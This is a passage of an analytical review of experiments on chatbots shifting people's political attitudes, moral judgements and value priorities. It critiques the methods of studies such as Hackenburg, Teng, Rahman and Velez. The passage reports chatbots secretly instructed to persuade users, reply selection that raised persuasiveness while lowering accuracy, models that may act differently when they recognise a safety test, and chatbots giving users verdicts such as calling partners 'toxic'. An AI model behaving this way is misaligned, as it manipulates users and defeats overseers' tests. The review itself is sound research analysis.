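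None of this influenced any users, and it is a guess that chatbots trained on conversations would develop the same tendency. If they did, the effect on people like the woman with the job offer would depend on who the chatbot treated as its grader. It would try to please her when training on her thumbs-up, but give the balanced answer the testers wanted during a safety test. Højmark and colleagues warn that a good result on such a test would then no longer distinguish a well-behaved model from one that only recognises what the test rewards.

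### Choosing the most persuasive reply

Training on approval is an indirect way to make a model influential, since a user can love a reply without being persuaded by it. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues targeted persuasion directly and measured the effect on real people. They ran three experiments on UK adults, using 19 models and 707 political issues. The experiments had 42,357 different participants, and the headline figure of 76,977 counts some of them more than once.

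Each participant rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed with statements about an issue. Most then talked for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position, and rated the statements again. The effect is the difference in final ratings between these people and a control group that had no such conversation.

The second experiment varied the persuasion method on two open Llama models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 405 billion. The researchers fine-tuned both models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. Separately, they used 56,283 conversations from the same experiment to train a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that predicted how much a reply would persuade the participant. At each turn the Llama model drafted 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted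 effect.

Imitation added 0.26 points to a baseline effect of 7.3, a gain statistically indistinguishable from zero. Choosing among replies added 2.32 points. It raised the small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The successful method did not change the talking model's parameters. A reward model chose among 12 drafts of each reply, so the method depends on the drafts being varied. Suppose a model would write a certain kind of reply one time in ten, and the reward model always likes that kind best. Participants will then see it on 72% of turns instead of 10%, because that is the chance that at least one of 12 drafts is of that kind (1 − 0.9¹²). A reply that the model would write one time in a thousand would still appear on only about 1% of turns. The method did less for commercial models, adding 0.63 points on average, possibly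 because, as Hackenburg and colleagues suggest, those models' drafts are more alike and leave the reward model less to choose from.

It is therefore misleading to cite this result as proof that fine-tuning makes chatbots persuasive. The paper counts reply selection as a form of post-training, and the University of Oxford's press summary, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), quotes Hackenburg as saying that small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". Fine-tuning did produce the reward model, but fine-tuning the chatbots themselves to persuade had no measurable benefit. None of the experiments used reinforcement learning to train a chatbot on the reward model's scores, which might well have had a larger effect.

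The study does contain evidence that training a chatbot can make it more persuasive, and it comes from OpenAI's own development of GPT-4o. The version from March 2025 moved people 3.5 points more than the version from August 2024, although the researchers believe that the two differed only in their post-training. By their estimate, training a model with a hundred times more computing power would add 3.2 points. OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed, so nobody outside the company can say which part of the training was responsible, or whether anyone there intended it. (The March version came out a month before the sycophantic one.)

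### What moved people, and for how long

The persuasion seems to have worked mainly through information. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight sets of instructions, and the most effective was to supply facts and evidence. Models given this instruction were more persuasive than those told to use stories, appeal to the listener's moral values or simply be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Reply selection also increased the number of claims the Llama models made.

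The claims became less accurate as the models made more of them. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. Its share of accurate claims was also 12.5 percentage points lower than the less persuasive August version's. Reply selection lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, while imitation, which had not made them more persuasive, raised it by 4.9. The false claims do not appear to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the large Llama model to make information up, its accuracy fell but its persuasiveness did not rise. It is more likely that accuracy fell because a model that has to make 25 claims in a conversation runs out of good ones.

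If new claims persuaded people, their attitudes and probably their beliefs changed, but not necessarily their values. The study did not measure values, and its account of how the persuasion worked gives little reason to think they changed.

Telling the models about the person they were talking to made surprisingly little difference. Personal information, which in some versions included age, politics and the reasons for the person's initial opinion, added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1. There was more to gain from tailoring in the experiment where chatbots learned to single out 2% of users, because Williams and colleagues built their users so that what pleased one group displeased the other. On political issues, real people seem to respond to the same arguments in much the same way. Advice about a marriage or a career may be closer to the Williams experiment than to political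 persuasion, since what would persuade the woman to move might mean nothing to someone else.

A month after the first experiment, the researchers asked participants for their views again and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained, which is a lot for a nine-minute conversation. They measured this for off-the-shelf GPT-4o without reply selection, so it is unknown whether the extra points gained by selecting replies would also last. It is also unclear how many people would complete such a conversation without being paid.

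The effect extends beyond survey answers to actions. In newer experiments reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), participants talked to frontier models that were trying to get them to sign one of eight real UK petitions, and the conversations had sizable effects on what people did. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons included nothing more recent than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3-beta, so the figures from Hackenburg and colleagues describe chatbots that are now well behind the best available.

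## Testing whether people's values move after talking to an AI

Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far chatbots moved people's attitudes on political issues. Testing whether a chatbot moves people's values is harder. Researchers have to choose a questionnaire that measures values, record where people started, compare them with people who did something else, measure them again later, and check whether any change shows up in cases the conversation didn't cover. A poor choice at any of these steps can make a passing mood or a statistical accident look like a change in values.

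### A questionnaire that measures rankings

Rahman and colleagues used the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR), which Schwartz developed with Jan Cieciuch. It consists of 57 short portraits, three for each of the nineteen values in the later version of Schwartz's theory. One portrait might describe someone who thinks it is important to be very successful, and another someone who thinks it is important to help the people close to them. Respondents rate how much each person resembles them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"), rather than rating "achievement" or "benevolence" by name.

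To turn these ratings into a ranking, researchers subtract each person's average across all the portraits from each of their scores. Suppose the woman with the job offer gives the success portraits a 4 and the caring portraits a 5, while her partner, who tends to give lower ratings, gives them a 2 and a 3. If her average is 4.5 and his is 2.5, both score −0.5 on success and +0.5 on caring. *Value incoherence precedes value change* describes the same correction for adolescents' answers, so researchers could also use the questionnaire to study the age group whose values are least settled.

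The correction makes scores add up to roughly zero, so a rise in one value lowers the others. Suppose the woman fills in a form with nineteen portraits, three of which concern self-enhancement. After talking to a chatbot, she moves up one step on those three and answers the other sixteen as before. Her average rises by 3/19, or 0.16. Her corrected score for self-enhancement rises by 0.84, and her corrected scores for everything else fall by 0.16, even though she cares about other people as much as she did before. That is reasonable in a measure of priorities, but a careless reader could mistake it for a loss of concern for others.

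In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, participants' corrected scores for self-transcendence also fell after the conversations, but their raw scores changed by only 0.01 to 0.20 points. Most of the change they reported was an increase in how much they cared about success.

The researchers' main measure was the difference between personal and social values. It is

(4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement)/7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence)/10,

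where each name stands for a person's average score on that group of values and the numbers reflect how many portraits the short form has for each group. Zero means equal weight on both sides. Subtracting a person's overall average from every score makes no difference here, because it cancels out. If the woman moves up one step on all three self-enhancement portraits, the measure rises by 3/7, or 0.43. This is almost exactly the largest shift that the researchers found.

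Rahman and colleagues questioned everyone three times and did not want anyone to see the same portrait twice, so they split the 57 portraits into three short forms of nineteen, with one portrait for each value. One portrait is too few to measure a value well, and even three may be too few. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* reports that the reliability of the nineteen scales in an earlier Chinese sample ranged from 0.43 to 0.83, where 1 would mean that a scale's portraits agreed perfectly. Rahman and colleagues therefore scored only the four broad groups of values. When they tried the short forms on 100 people, the scores correlated between 0.88 and 0.97 with scores from the full questionnaire.

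Average scores on the short forms differed by up to 0.37 points, about as large as the effect the experiment found. If everyone had filled in the same form after the conversation, a difference between forms could have been mistaken for a change in priorities. The researchers avoided this by varying the order of the forms in the same way in every group.

### What value experiments achieve without AI

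Psychologists were changing people's answers to value questionnaires long before chatbots. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 experiments that tried to do so. The reported effect sizes were mostly small to medium. The usual measure is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (how spread out people's scores are). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. At *d* = 0.4, the average person in the treated group scores higher than about 66% of the comparison group.

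Brief cues can produce an effect of that size. In one of the experiments, students familiar with both Chinese and Western culture looked at ten pictures. Those who saw Western pictures gave more importance to personal values (*d* = 0.40), and those who saw Chinese pictures gave more to social values (*d* = 0.43). In another, teenagers watched scenes from the film *Into the Wild* and afterwards rated universalism higher (*d* = 0.40) and conservation lower (*d* = 0.53). Ten pictures are unlikely to have made the students more selfish people. Psychologists call this effect priming, in which a cue brings some values to mind and people who answer a questionnaire at that moment rate those values as more important than they otherwise would.

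The effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. Sharon Arieli and colleagues designed a 30-minute task to make students care more about others. The students read evidence about the benefits of helping, ticked off helpful things they had done, described one of them, and wrote an essay to persuade others that kindness matters. The importance they gave to self-transcendence rose (*d* = 0.53). In a separate experiment with 58 students, the effect was 0.43 after four weeks.

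Only one study of a brief task in the review followed up after three months. It asked Japanese participants to imagine how they would feel if they lived up to various values. Many of those values rose in importance at first, but after three months only protecting the environment, social justice and social order were still more important to participants than before. Russo and colleagues suspect that political debate in Japan at the time had reinforced social justice and social order. The largest changes came from an experiment that kept four people in a simulated space habitat for 180 days, but it had a very small sample and no comparison group.

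Most of the participants in these experiments were students, and Russo and colleagues warn that experiments that found no change may not have been published. The true effects are therefore probably smaller than the reported ones, but the reported ones are still useful for comparison. An AI that shifts people's scores on a value questionnaire by *d* = 0.4 straight after a conversation has had about the same effect as showing them ten pictures. An effect that lasted a month would be more impressive.

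### Where people started

Random assignment makes groups alike on average, so an experiment can do without a baseline measurement. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports one experiment without a baseline and another with one. The 2,582 participants wrote short essays, some with an AI that suggested how to finish their sentences and always favored the same side. When one participant, asked whether the death penalty should be illegal, typed "In my view", the AI suggested completing the sentence with an argument that the death penalty is cruel and unconstitutional.

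*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools and gave their opinion only afterwards. On a five-point scale, those whose AI favoured testing ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. In the second, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their views weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who wrote with the AI moved from their earlier views towards its position, while the control group did not move. Asking weeks ahead also makes people less likely to remember and repeat their first answers, or to guess what the researchers are testing.

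A baseline can mislead if researchers use it to decide what happens to each participant. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong to rate how immoral the acts in eight scenarios were, from 1 to 9. In one scenario a manager promotes a relative who performs badly, and in another a teacher hits a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. Participants rated each act, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the act again. In four of the scenarios, the chatbot discussed the act and had secret instructions to change the participant's mind. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

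The ratings moved in the direction the chatbot pushed. Among the 26 people it had pushed in both directions who came back for the follow-up, high ratings fell from an average of 7.49 to 7.10 and low ones rose from 3.19 to 4.44. But some movement of this kind would be likely even if the chatbot had done nothing. A rating reflects a person's lasting view, but also temporary influences such as their mood or a detail that happened to strike them. These influences probably contribute to unusually high or low ratings and are unlikely to recur in the same form, so extreme ratings tend to drift back towards the average when people rate again. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and Teng and colleagues' chatbot nearly always pushed in the same direction as the drift.

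A simple formula gives the size of the drift:

expected second rating = average + *r* × (first rating − average),

where *r* is the correlation between people's first and second ratings when nobody tries to influence them. The average first rating was 6.06. Nobody knows *r* for these scenarios, but suppose it is 0.8, which is fairly high for ratings of this kind. High ratings would then drift from 7.49 to 6.06 + 0.8 × 1.43, or about 7.20, without any help from the chatbot. Low ones would drift from 3.19 to 6.06 − 0.8 × 2.87, or about 3.76.

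On that assumption, drift accounts for about three-quarters of the fall in the high ratings and a little under half of the rise in the low ones. The result for leniency is fragile, because drift would account for the whole fall if *r* were about 0.73 instead of 0.8. It would also do so with *r* at 0.8 if the true average were 5.58, the average first rating of the control scenarios among everyone who returned, since the expected second rating would then be 7.11. The result for strictness is more robust, because *r* would have to be as low as 0.56 for drift to account for the whole rise.

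Teng and colleagues anticipated this objection. Participants had rated the control scenarios before and after chatting about something harmless, and the supplement divides these scenarios into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below. Drift should affect these ratings too. Neither set changed significantly over the five minutes, and the ratings that the chatbot had argued against moved more than the matching control ratings in both directions (*p* = 0.045 for leniency and 0.008 for strictness). This is a good answer for the immediate effect. People can remember a rating they gave five minutes ago, so *r* over that interval is probably well above 0.8. The evidence for leniency is still weak, since 0.045 is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

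### What the comparison group did

The size of an effect depends on what it is measured against. Rahman and colleagues assigned 50 people each to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and a control group. Everyone first gave advice on one dilemma without AI and filled in a value form. For the second dilemma, the chat groups talked to their chatbot for up to ten minutes before giving advice, while the control group read a fixed text of about 350 words. Everyone then filled in another form.

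Compared with the control group, participants' priorities moved towards personal values by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini (*d* = 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37). All the groups initially gave social values more weight than personal values, but after the chats, the chat groups gave personal values slightly more. These effects are in the same range as those in Russo and colleagues' review, although most of the experiments in that review were meant to change values, while Rahman and colleagues' chatbots had instructions not to advocate any.

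The researchers produced the control group's text by having the same three models restate the considerations in each dilemma and then merging the results. The figures therefore show the effect of a conversation beyond that of reading AI text. The total effect of using AI could be larger or smaller, and would be larger if the text itself had pushed readers towards personal values. The control group showed little sign of this, since its values moved about a third as much as the chat groups' and mostly towards openness to change. But that movement also includes any effect of giving advice and answering questions about values for a second time, so it does not isolate the effect of the text.

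A chatbot could also raise considerations that were not in the dilemma, whereas the fixed text added none. The shift could therefore come from new considerations, the exchange itself, or the chat groups' four or so extra minutes, and each cause would call for a different remedy. For example, if new considerations were responsible, a developer could check which ones the chatbot tends to bring up.

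Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models' own leaning caused the shift. Earlier audits found that commercial chatbots express the values of Western, educated and rich populations, which tend to stress autonomy and achievement. This would explain why three companies' chatbots moved people in nearly the same direction. But because all three models share that leaning, testing the idea would require a model with a different one, such as one of those Li and colleagues trained on documents about values. People's opinions of the chatbot did not predict how far their priorities moved, so liking it does not seem to be the explanation.

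Williams-Ceci and colleagues used a better comparison to isolate the effect of interaction. In their first experiment, one group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, without any autocomplete. The list changed people's attitudes less than the autocomplete suggestions did, which fits older research showing that people's attitudes tend to follow what they have just written. Arieli's students, who wrote essays praising kindness, may have changed partly for the same reason.

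However, about 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of its suggestions, and their attitudes moved too. Because they chose to reject the suggestions, they may have differed from the control group in other ways, so this comparison is less reliable than one between randomly assigned groups. If the finding is right, people can be influenced by suggestions they reject, perhaps because the suggestions bring one side's arguments to mind while they are deciding what to say.

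Few people noticed the AI's bias. About three-quarters of those who wrote with it called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. This suggests that a disclaimer may not protect users. It also makes it less likely that people were just repeating the AI's position to be agreeable, since those who knew it was biased had a reason not to.

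Teng and colleagues' control conversations were about harmless topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Ratings changed more after a persuasive conversation about a teacher's ruler than after a chat about pets, but this comparison does not separate the chatbot's persuasion from the effect of discussing the scenario at all. The researchers had told the persuasive chatbot to moderate extreme ratings, and five minutes of considering both sides might do that even if the chatbot weren't trying to. A third set of conversations, in which a neutral chatbot discussed the same scenarios, would have separated the two effects.

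### Measuring again later

Rahman and colleagues then gave everyone a third dilemma without any AI, followed by a final value form. By then the differences between the chat groups and the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. Most of the narrowing came from the chat groups, whose scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points. About a third came from the control group, whose score rose by 0.11. Both the chat groups and the control group ended up somewhat more focused on personal values than when they arrived. Without a control group, the researchers might have reported that part of the shift had lasted.

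The experiment could easily have missed a lasting shift of 0.1 or 0.2 points. The researchers calculated that a comparison between two of the chat groups, with 50 people in each, could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.37 points or more. Smaller shifts would matter if they added up over many conversations. The groups also differed in one respect at the end. Some people rate some values much higher than others, while other people rate them all about the same, and this variation had narrowed in the chat groups compared with the control group. It isn't clear why, but part of the difference arose because people in the control group had come to vary more.

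Teng and colleagues waited much longer, 14 to 16 days, before 47 of their participants rated the same eight scenarios again. The ratings that the chatbot had pushed down averaged 6.97, and those it had pushed up averaged 4.67. Both averages were as far from their starting points as they had been just after the conversations, or slightly further. The researchers conclude that the effects persisted and grew stronger.

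Regression to the mean is a more serious problem over two weeks than over five minutes, because people forget their earlier ratings and *r* falls. The control scenarios show that it happened, since those with first ratings above 5 fell significantly during the two weeks. The ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed where they were, and Teng and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But the same pattern would appear if the chatbot lowered a rating by half a point at once and an untouched rating drifted down by half a point over the next two weeks. Both ratings would end up in the same place, so the chatbot would have made no lasting difference.

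The useful comparison is between the total change from first rating to last in persuaded scenarios and the same change in control scenarios that started equally high or low. Teng and colleagues' supplement instead compares ratings from just after the conversations with those from two weeks later.

Their overall measure does not solve the problem either. They calculated a "persuasion index", the proportional change in a participant's ratings, which after two weeks averaged 0.158 for the persuaded scenarios and 0.030 for the control ones (*p* = 0.043). For the persuaded scenarios, the index counts movement in the chatbot's direction as positive, so drift towards the middle nearly always raises it. For the control scenarios, it counts rises as positive and falls as negative, so drifts in opposite directions cancel out. The persuaded scenarios would therefore tend to have a higher average even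 if the chatbot had no effect.

The effect on strictness probably lasted to some extent. The low ratings rose by 1.48 points over the two weeks, and drift alone could explain this only if *r* were about 0.48, which is possible but rather low. It is much less certain that the effect on leniency lasted.

The published effect sizes also need care. For the immediate shift towards strictness, Teng and colleagues report *d* = 1.576, which would be very large for a five-minute chat. The usual formula, applied to their published averages and standard deviations, gives 1.25/1.32, or about 0.95. For leniency they report 0.735, and the same formula gives about 0.45. After two weeks the formula gives 0.95 and 0.53, while the paper reports 1.038 for leniency and either 2.069 or 2.269 for strictness, because its abstract and main text disagree. Researchers calculate *d* for repeated measurements in several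 ways, some of which produce larger numbers. But for the immediate difference in the persuasion index, the paper gives 0.181, far below the 0.85 or so that the same formula gives.

The claim that the effects grew stronger is based on these effect sizes, but the ratings did not change significantly between the end of the conversations and the follow-up.

Other research makes it plausible that a short conversation with an AI can have effects that last for weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues found that over a third of GPT-4o's effect on political attitudes remained after a month. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by an average of about 20%, and that the reduction had not faded two months later. In both cases the chatbot gave people reasons to change their minds about something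 specific, and they could remember those reasons afterwards.

Rahman and colleagues' effect may have faded so much faster because participants spent ten minutes thinking about careers without learning anything in particular, then thought about something else when they reached the next dilemma. A participant who learns that a conspiracy theory has a factual error keeps that knowledge.

### Whether the change reaches new cases

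Teng and colleagues' participants judged the same eight scenarios each time, so a changed judgment may not reflect a change in the "moral values" their title refers to. Someone who decides that the manager who promoted a relative was less to blame may care about fairness as much as before. She may have accepted that the relative had potential or that small firms often work that way, or she may remember what she said last time. To find out whether she cares less about fairness, the researchers could have shown her a new scenario with the same conflict, such as a teacher who gives the best part in the school play to a friend's child, or asked her to fill in the PVQ-RR.

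Teng and colleagues also asked how much punishment the person in each scenario deserved. If participants had come to take a kind of wrongdoing more or less seriously in general, we might expect their views on punishment to move too. These views shifted slightly in the chatbot's direction straight after the conversations, but after two weeks they no longer differed overall from those in the control scenarios. Teng and colleagues point out that punishment is a separate judgement and that their chatbot's instructions did not mention it. Both points are fair, but they also suggest that the chatbot changed little besides the answer it was told to change.

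Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested new cases more carefully in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, though they studied perception rather than values. They showed people sets of twelve faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder. Fifty people answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a slight bias. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

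The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When a network cannot predict individual answers, it can still gain accuracy by favouring the more common one, just as someone betting on a slightly unfair coin should always choose the more likely side. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training a network on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad". It learned to answer "more sad" every time. A similar effect may explain why Liu and colleagues' chatbots exaggerated the balance of opinion in their training data.

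New participants then judged 300 sets of faces. For each set they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer, and could change theirs. Their first answer is the important measure because it reflects what they had learned from earlier sets and carried over to a new one. Participants answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before seeing any of the network's answers. By the last block of sets, 61.4% of their first answers were "more sad". People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such increase.

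This was partly because the network's answers were more biased than people's, and partly because participants believed the answers came from an AI. The figure in the last block was 55.3% when the researchers told participants that the network's answers came from a person, and 54.6% when they told them that people's answers came from an AI.

This is experimental evidence for the loop in which people influence models and models influence people. But Glickman and Sharot tested only one round of it. They did not train a second network on the more biased answers, so the "snowball effect" they describe is a reasonable prediction and not yet a result. They also leave open whether the bias lasts beyond the session. The influence can be beneficial, too. In another of their tasks, people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. Those who worked with a biased algorithm became more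 biased and underestimated how much it had affected them, while those who worked with an accurate one became more accurate.

In an experiment closer to everyday social judgement, the researchers asked Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. One group of participants looked at these images, three at a time for a second and a half. Before and after, they picked the most likely financial manager from photographs of six people of different races and sexes. They chose the white man 32% of the time before and 38% after, while a control group that looked at abstract patterns hardly changed. This is a change in a stereotype, a belief about who does what, and it need not involve a change in values, since someone could come to expect financial managers to be white men and still think it just as unjust.

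These results may also not apply to values, because questions about faces and dots have correct answers. Glickman and Sharot observe that it can be rational for people to learn from an AI they think is better at the task. The woman with the job offer may trust a chatbot's estimate of her partner's chances of finding work but see no reason to defer to it on how much his happiness should count. A separate experiment is needed to test whether people defer to AI on questions about values, and whether they keep doing so on new ones.

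Rahman and colleagues have come closest. They used a different dilemma at each stage and a questionnaire that mentions none of them, so they could have detected a shift that carried over to new cases. By the third dilemma, the shift had almost disappeared. But their chatbots were meant not to persuade anyone. Repeating the experiment with a chatbot that leaned in one direction, a neutral chatbot for comparison and another questionnaire a month later would test the claim in the title of Teng and colleagues' paper.

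The table sets the results side by side, with Arieli's task as the yardstick.

| Experiment | What moved | How far | How long it lasted | Did it reach new cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-hour task without AI, reviewed by Russo and colleagues | Importance of caring about others | *d* = 0.53 | *d* = 0.43 after four weeks, in a separate experiment | Yes, on a general value questionnaire |
| Rahman and colleagues: chatbots told not to advocate | Value priorities, towards personal values | 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (*d* = 0.37 to 0.51) | Almost gone by the next task | Only briefly: it appeared on a general value questionnaire, then faded |
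| Teng and colleagues: chatbot told to shift judgements | Moral judgements of particular acts | 0.39 points more lenient or 1.25 points stricter on a nine-point scale, including any drift | Still visible after two weeks, but drift may explain much of it | Not tested |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues: biased autocomplete | Attitudes to the issue people wrote about | Almost half a point on a five-point scale | Not measured beyond the short term | Not tested |
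| Glickman and Sharot: biased network | Judgements of whether faces look sad | "More sad" answers rose from 50% to 61% | Not measured after the session | Yes, to new faces in the same task |
| Glickman and Sharot: AI-generated images | Beliefs about who is likely to be a financial manager | Choice of white men rose from 32% to 38% | Not measured after the session | Yes, to photographs of other people |

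## Looking for value change in everyday use

The woman with the job offer may keep talking to her chatbot every day for years after she decides. Small shifts in her values could then add up to a change that no one-hour experiment would detect. Ordinary life could also make the effect smaller than in a laboratory, because days may pass between conversations on the same subject, she chooses which chatbot to use and what to ask it, and she still talks to her partner, friends and colleagues.

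### How daily shifts add up

Suppose each day's conversation shifts her priorities by an amount *d*, and a share *r* of the total shift carries over to the next day. The total is *d* after one day, *d* + *rd* after two and *d* + *rd* + *r*²*d* after three. It eventually settles at

*d*/(1 − *r*),

because at that point each conversation adds exactly as much as fades before the next one.

The chatbots that Rahman and colleagues tested shifted people's priorities by 0.31 to 0.43 points, so 0.4 is a reasonable value for *d*. If *r* is 0.1, the total settles at 0.44, which is hardly more than the effect of one conversation. If *r* is 0.9, the total passes 2 within a week and settles at 4.0. A shift of 4.0 is implausible because people answer the questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 6, so someone who had weighed personal and social values equally would end up giving nearly the most extreme answers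 possible.

Persistence therefore matters more than the size of one effect. Doubling *d* doubles the total, while raising *r* from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies it by nine. A daily shift of 0.02 points is far too small for most experiments to detect, but it would build up to a full point if 98% of the total carried over each day.

For value priorities, the little evidence available suggests that *r* is low. The effect Rahman and colleagues found had almost disappeared by the next task in the same session. However, their experiment could have missed a remaining shift of 0.1 or 0.2 points. If that much lasted until the next day, *r* would be 0.25 or 0.5, and the total shift would level off at 0.53 or 0.8 points.

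Changes in attitudes last longer, and the formula overestimates how much they build up because it assumes that *d* stays the same. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on political attitudes remained after a month. If the effect faded at a steady rate, *r* would be about 0.97, and daily conversations would build up to about thirty times the effect of one, or more than 200 points on a 100-point scale. But *d* would shrink, because a second conversation repeats many of the first one's arguments, and someone who has already been persuaded has less room to move.

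A more realistic version gives the chatbot a fixed position. Suppose it leans one point further towards personal values than she does at first, and each conversation closes 40% of the remaining distance. The first shift is still 0.4, but the total now settles at 0.43 if *r* is 0.1 and at 0.87 if *r* is 0.9. The higher persistence still doubles the total, but the chatbot can't move her past its own position. This limit doesn't apply to a flattering chatbot, because its position moves with hers.

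### A chatbot needs an opening

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested repetition directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot app and recruited 3,160 American voters, who first used an ordinary version for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Others used an ordinary version, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

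Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 shift from the single open conversation. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the covert effect was growing.

One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to argue. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, although the researchers had chosen a topic close to everyday talk about jobs and money. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the covert version had seen the chatbot raise basic income, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to the app. Even then, 40% never saw it come up. When the chatbot did raise it, it typically used about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

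The rarity of the covert arguments doesn't fully explain why views changed so little. Velez and colleagues estimate that the people who did receive them moved by only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations had suggested more openings for the arguments received them more than twice as often as those with the fewest openings, but were no more persuaded.

Part of the gap probably arose because the covert effect had time to fade, whereas the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. The covert effect was 0.099 among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one in the last seven days. These groups may have differed from other users in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. In a side experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot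 that presented it favourably. Attitudes shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later, which suggests that a conversation about a subject can have a longer-lasting effect than a passing remark.

The covert version also had a drawback for its maker, because its users were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

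This is good evidence that a company would struggle to change opinions on one policy by quietly editing a chatbot's instructions. It is weaker evidence about a general leaning. A chatbot that favours personal ambition can express that leaning whenever the woman asks about work, money or how to spend a weekend, without steering the conversation. Also, Velez and colleagues changed only the instructions, and they note that further training can make a model more persuasive.

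### When people ask a chatbot to judge

Some users ask a chatbot to settle questions of value. Sharma and colleagues used 1.5 million conversations held on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025 to estimate how often this happens. To protect privacy, they had AI models rate the conversations and summarise the patterns. On a test set, the models' ratings were within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time.

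The researchers count a value judgement as distorted if it is not authentic to the person's own values. Since a transcript seldom reveals what those values are, they mainly rated the potential for distortion, which arises when a user hands moral judgements over to the AI. They used four levels:

- **None.** The AI helps the user clarify their own values and offers several perspectives.
- **Mild.** The user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion but keeps the final say.
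- **Moderate.** The user regularly treats the AI as a judge of right and wrong, for instance by asking whether they are a good person.
- **Severe.** The user systematically hands over moral judgement and may trust nobody else's.

If the woman asked once whether her partner was being unfair, the conversation would probably count as mild, but it would be moderate or worse if she asked for a verdict on every argument they had.

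Severe cases made up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 10,000 to 100,000 severe cases a day. In the moderate and severe cases, users nearly always asked for the verdict themselves, and they rarely argued with it. The AI most often judged people in the user's life. In one group of severe cases about romantic relationships, it called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them.

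Relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of any topic, at about 8%, compared with less than 1% for software development. This rate includes moderate as well as severe cases, and it combines value distortion with two other risks, false beliefs about reality and handing over decisions or actions. It therefore doesn't show how many conversations about relationships distort people's values. But the woman is having the kind of conversation in which these risks, taken together, were most common.

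In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgements got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. A company that trained on such ratings could end up rewarding its model for giving verdicts. However, the ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that left the judgement to them. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model of the kind used to train Claude, and it neither clearly favoured nor clearly discouraged verdicts.

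In the 1.5 million conversations, the researchers detected no actual distortion of value judgements. They found users who had adopted false beliefs (0.048% of conversations) or acted against their own values (0.018%), such as people who sent a message the AI had drafted and then wrote that it "wasn't me". The rated conversations may have included a few distorted value judgements, since the paper reports that conversations flagged for them got fewer thumbs-up than average.

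Finding no cases among 1.5 million conversations suggests that cases a transcript can reveal occur at a rate below about 1 in 500,000. The true rate could be higher, because the method depended on users expressing regret or recognising the harm in the same conversation. Someone who regrets a decision a month later has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot. A user whose values have changed may feel no regret, because she now judges the decision by her new values.

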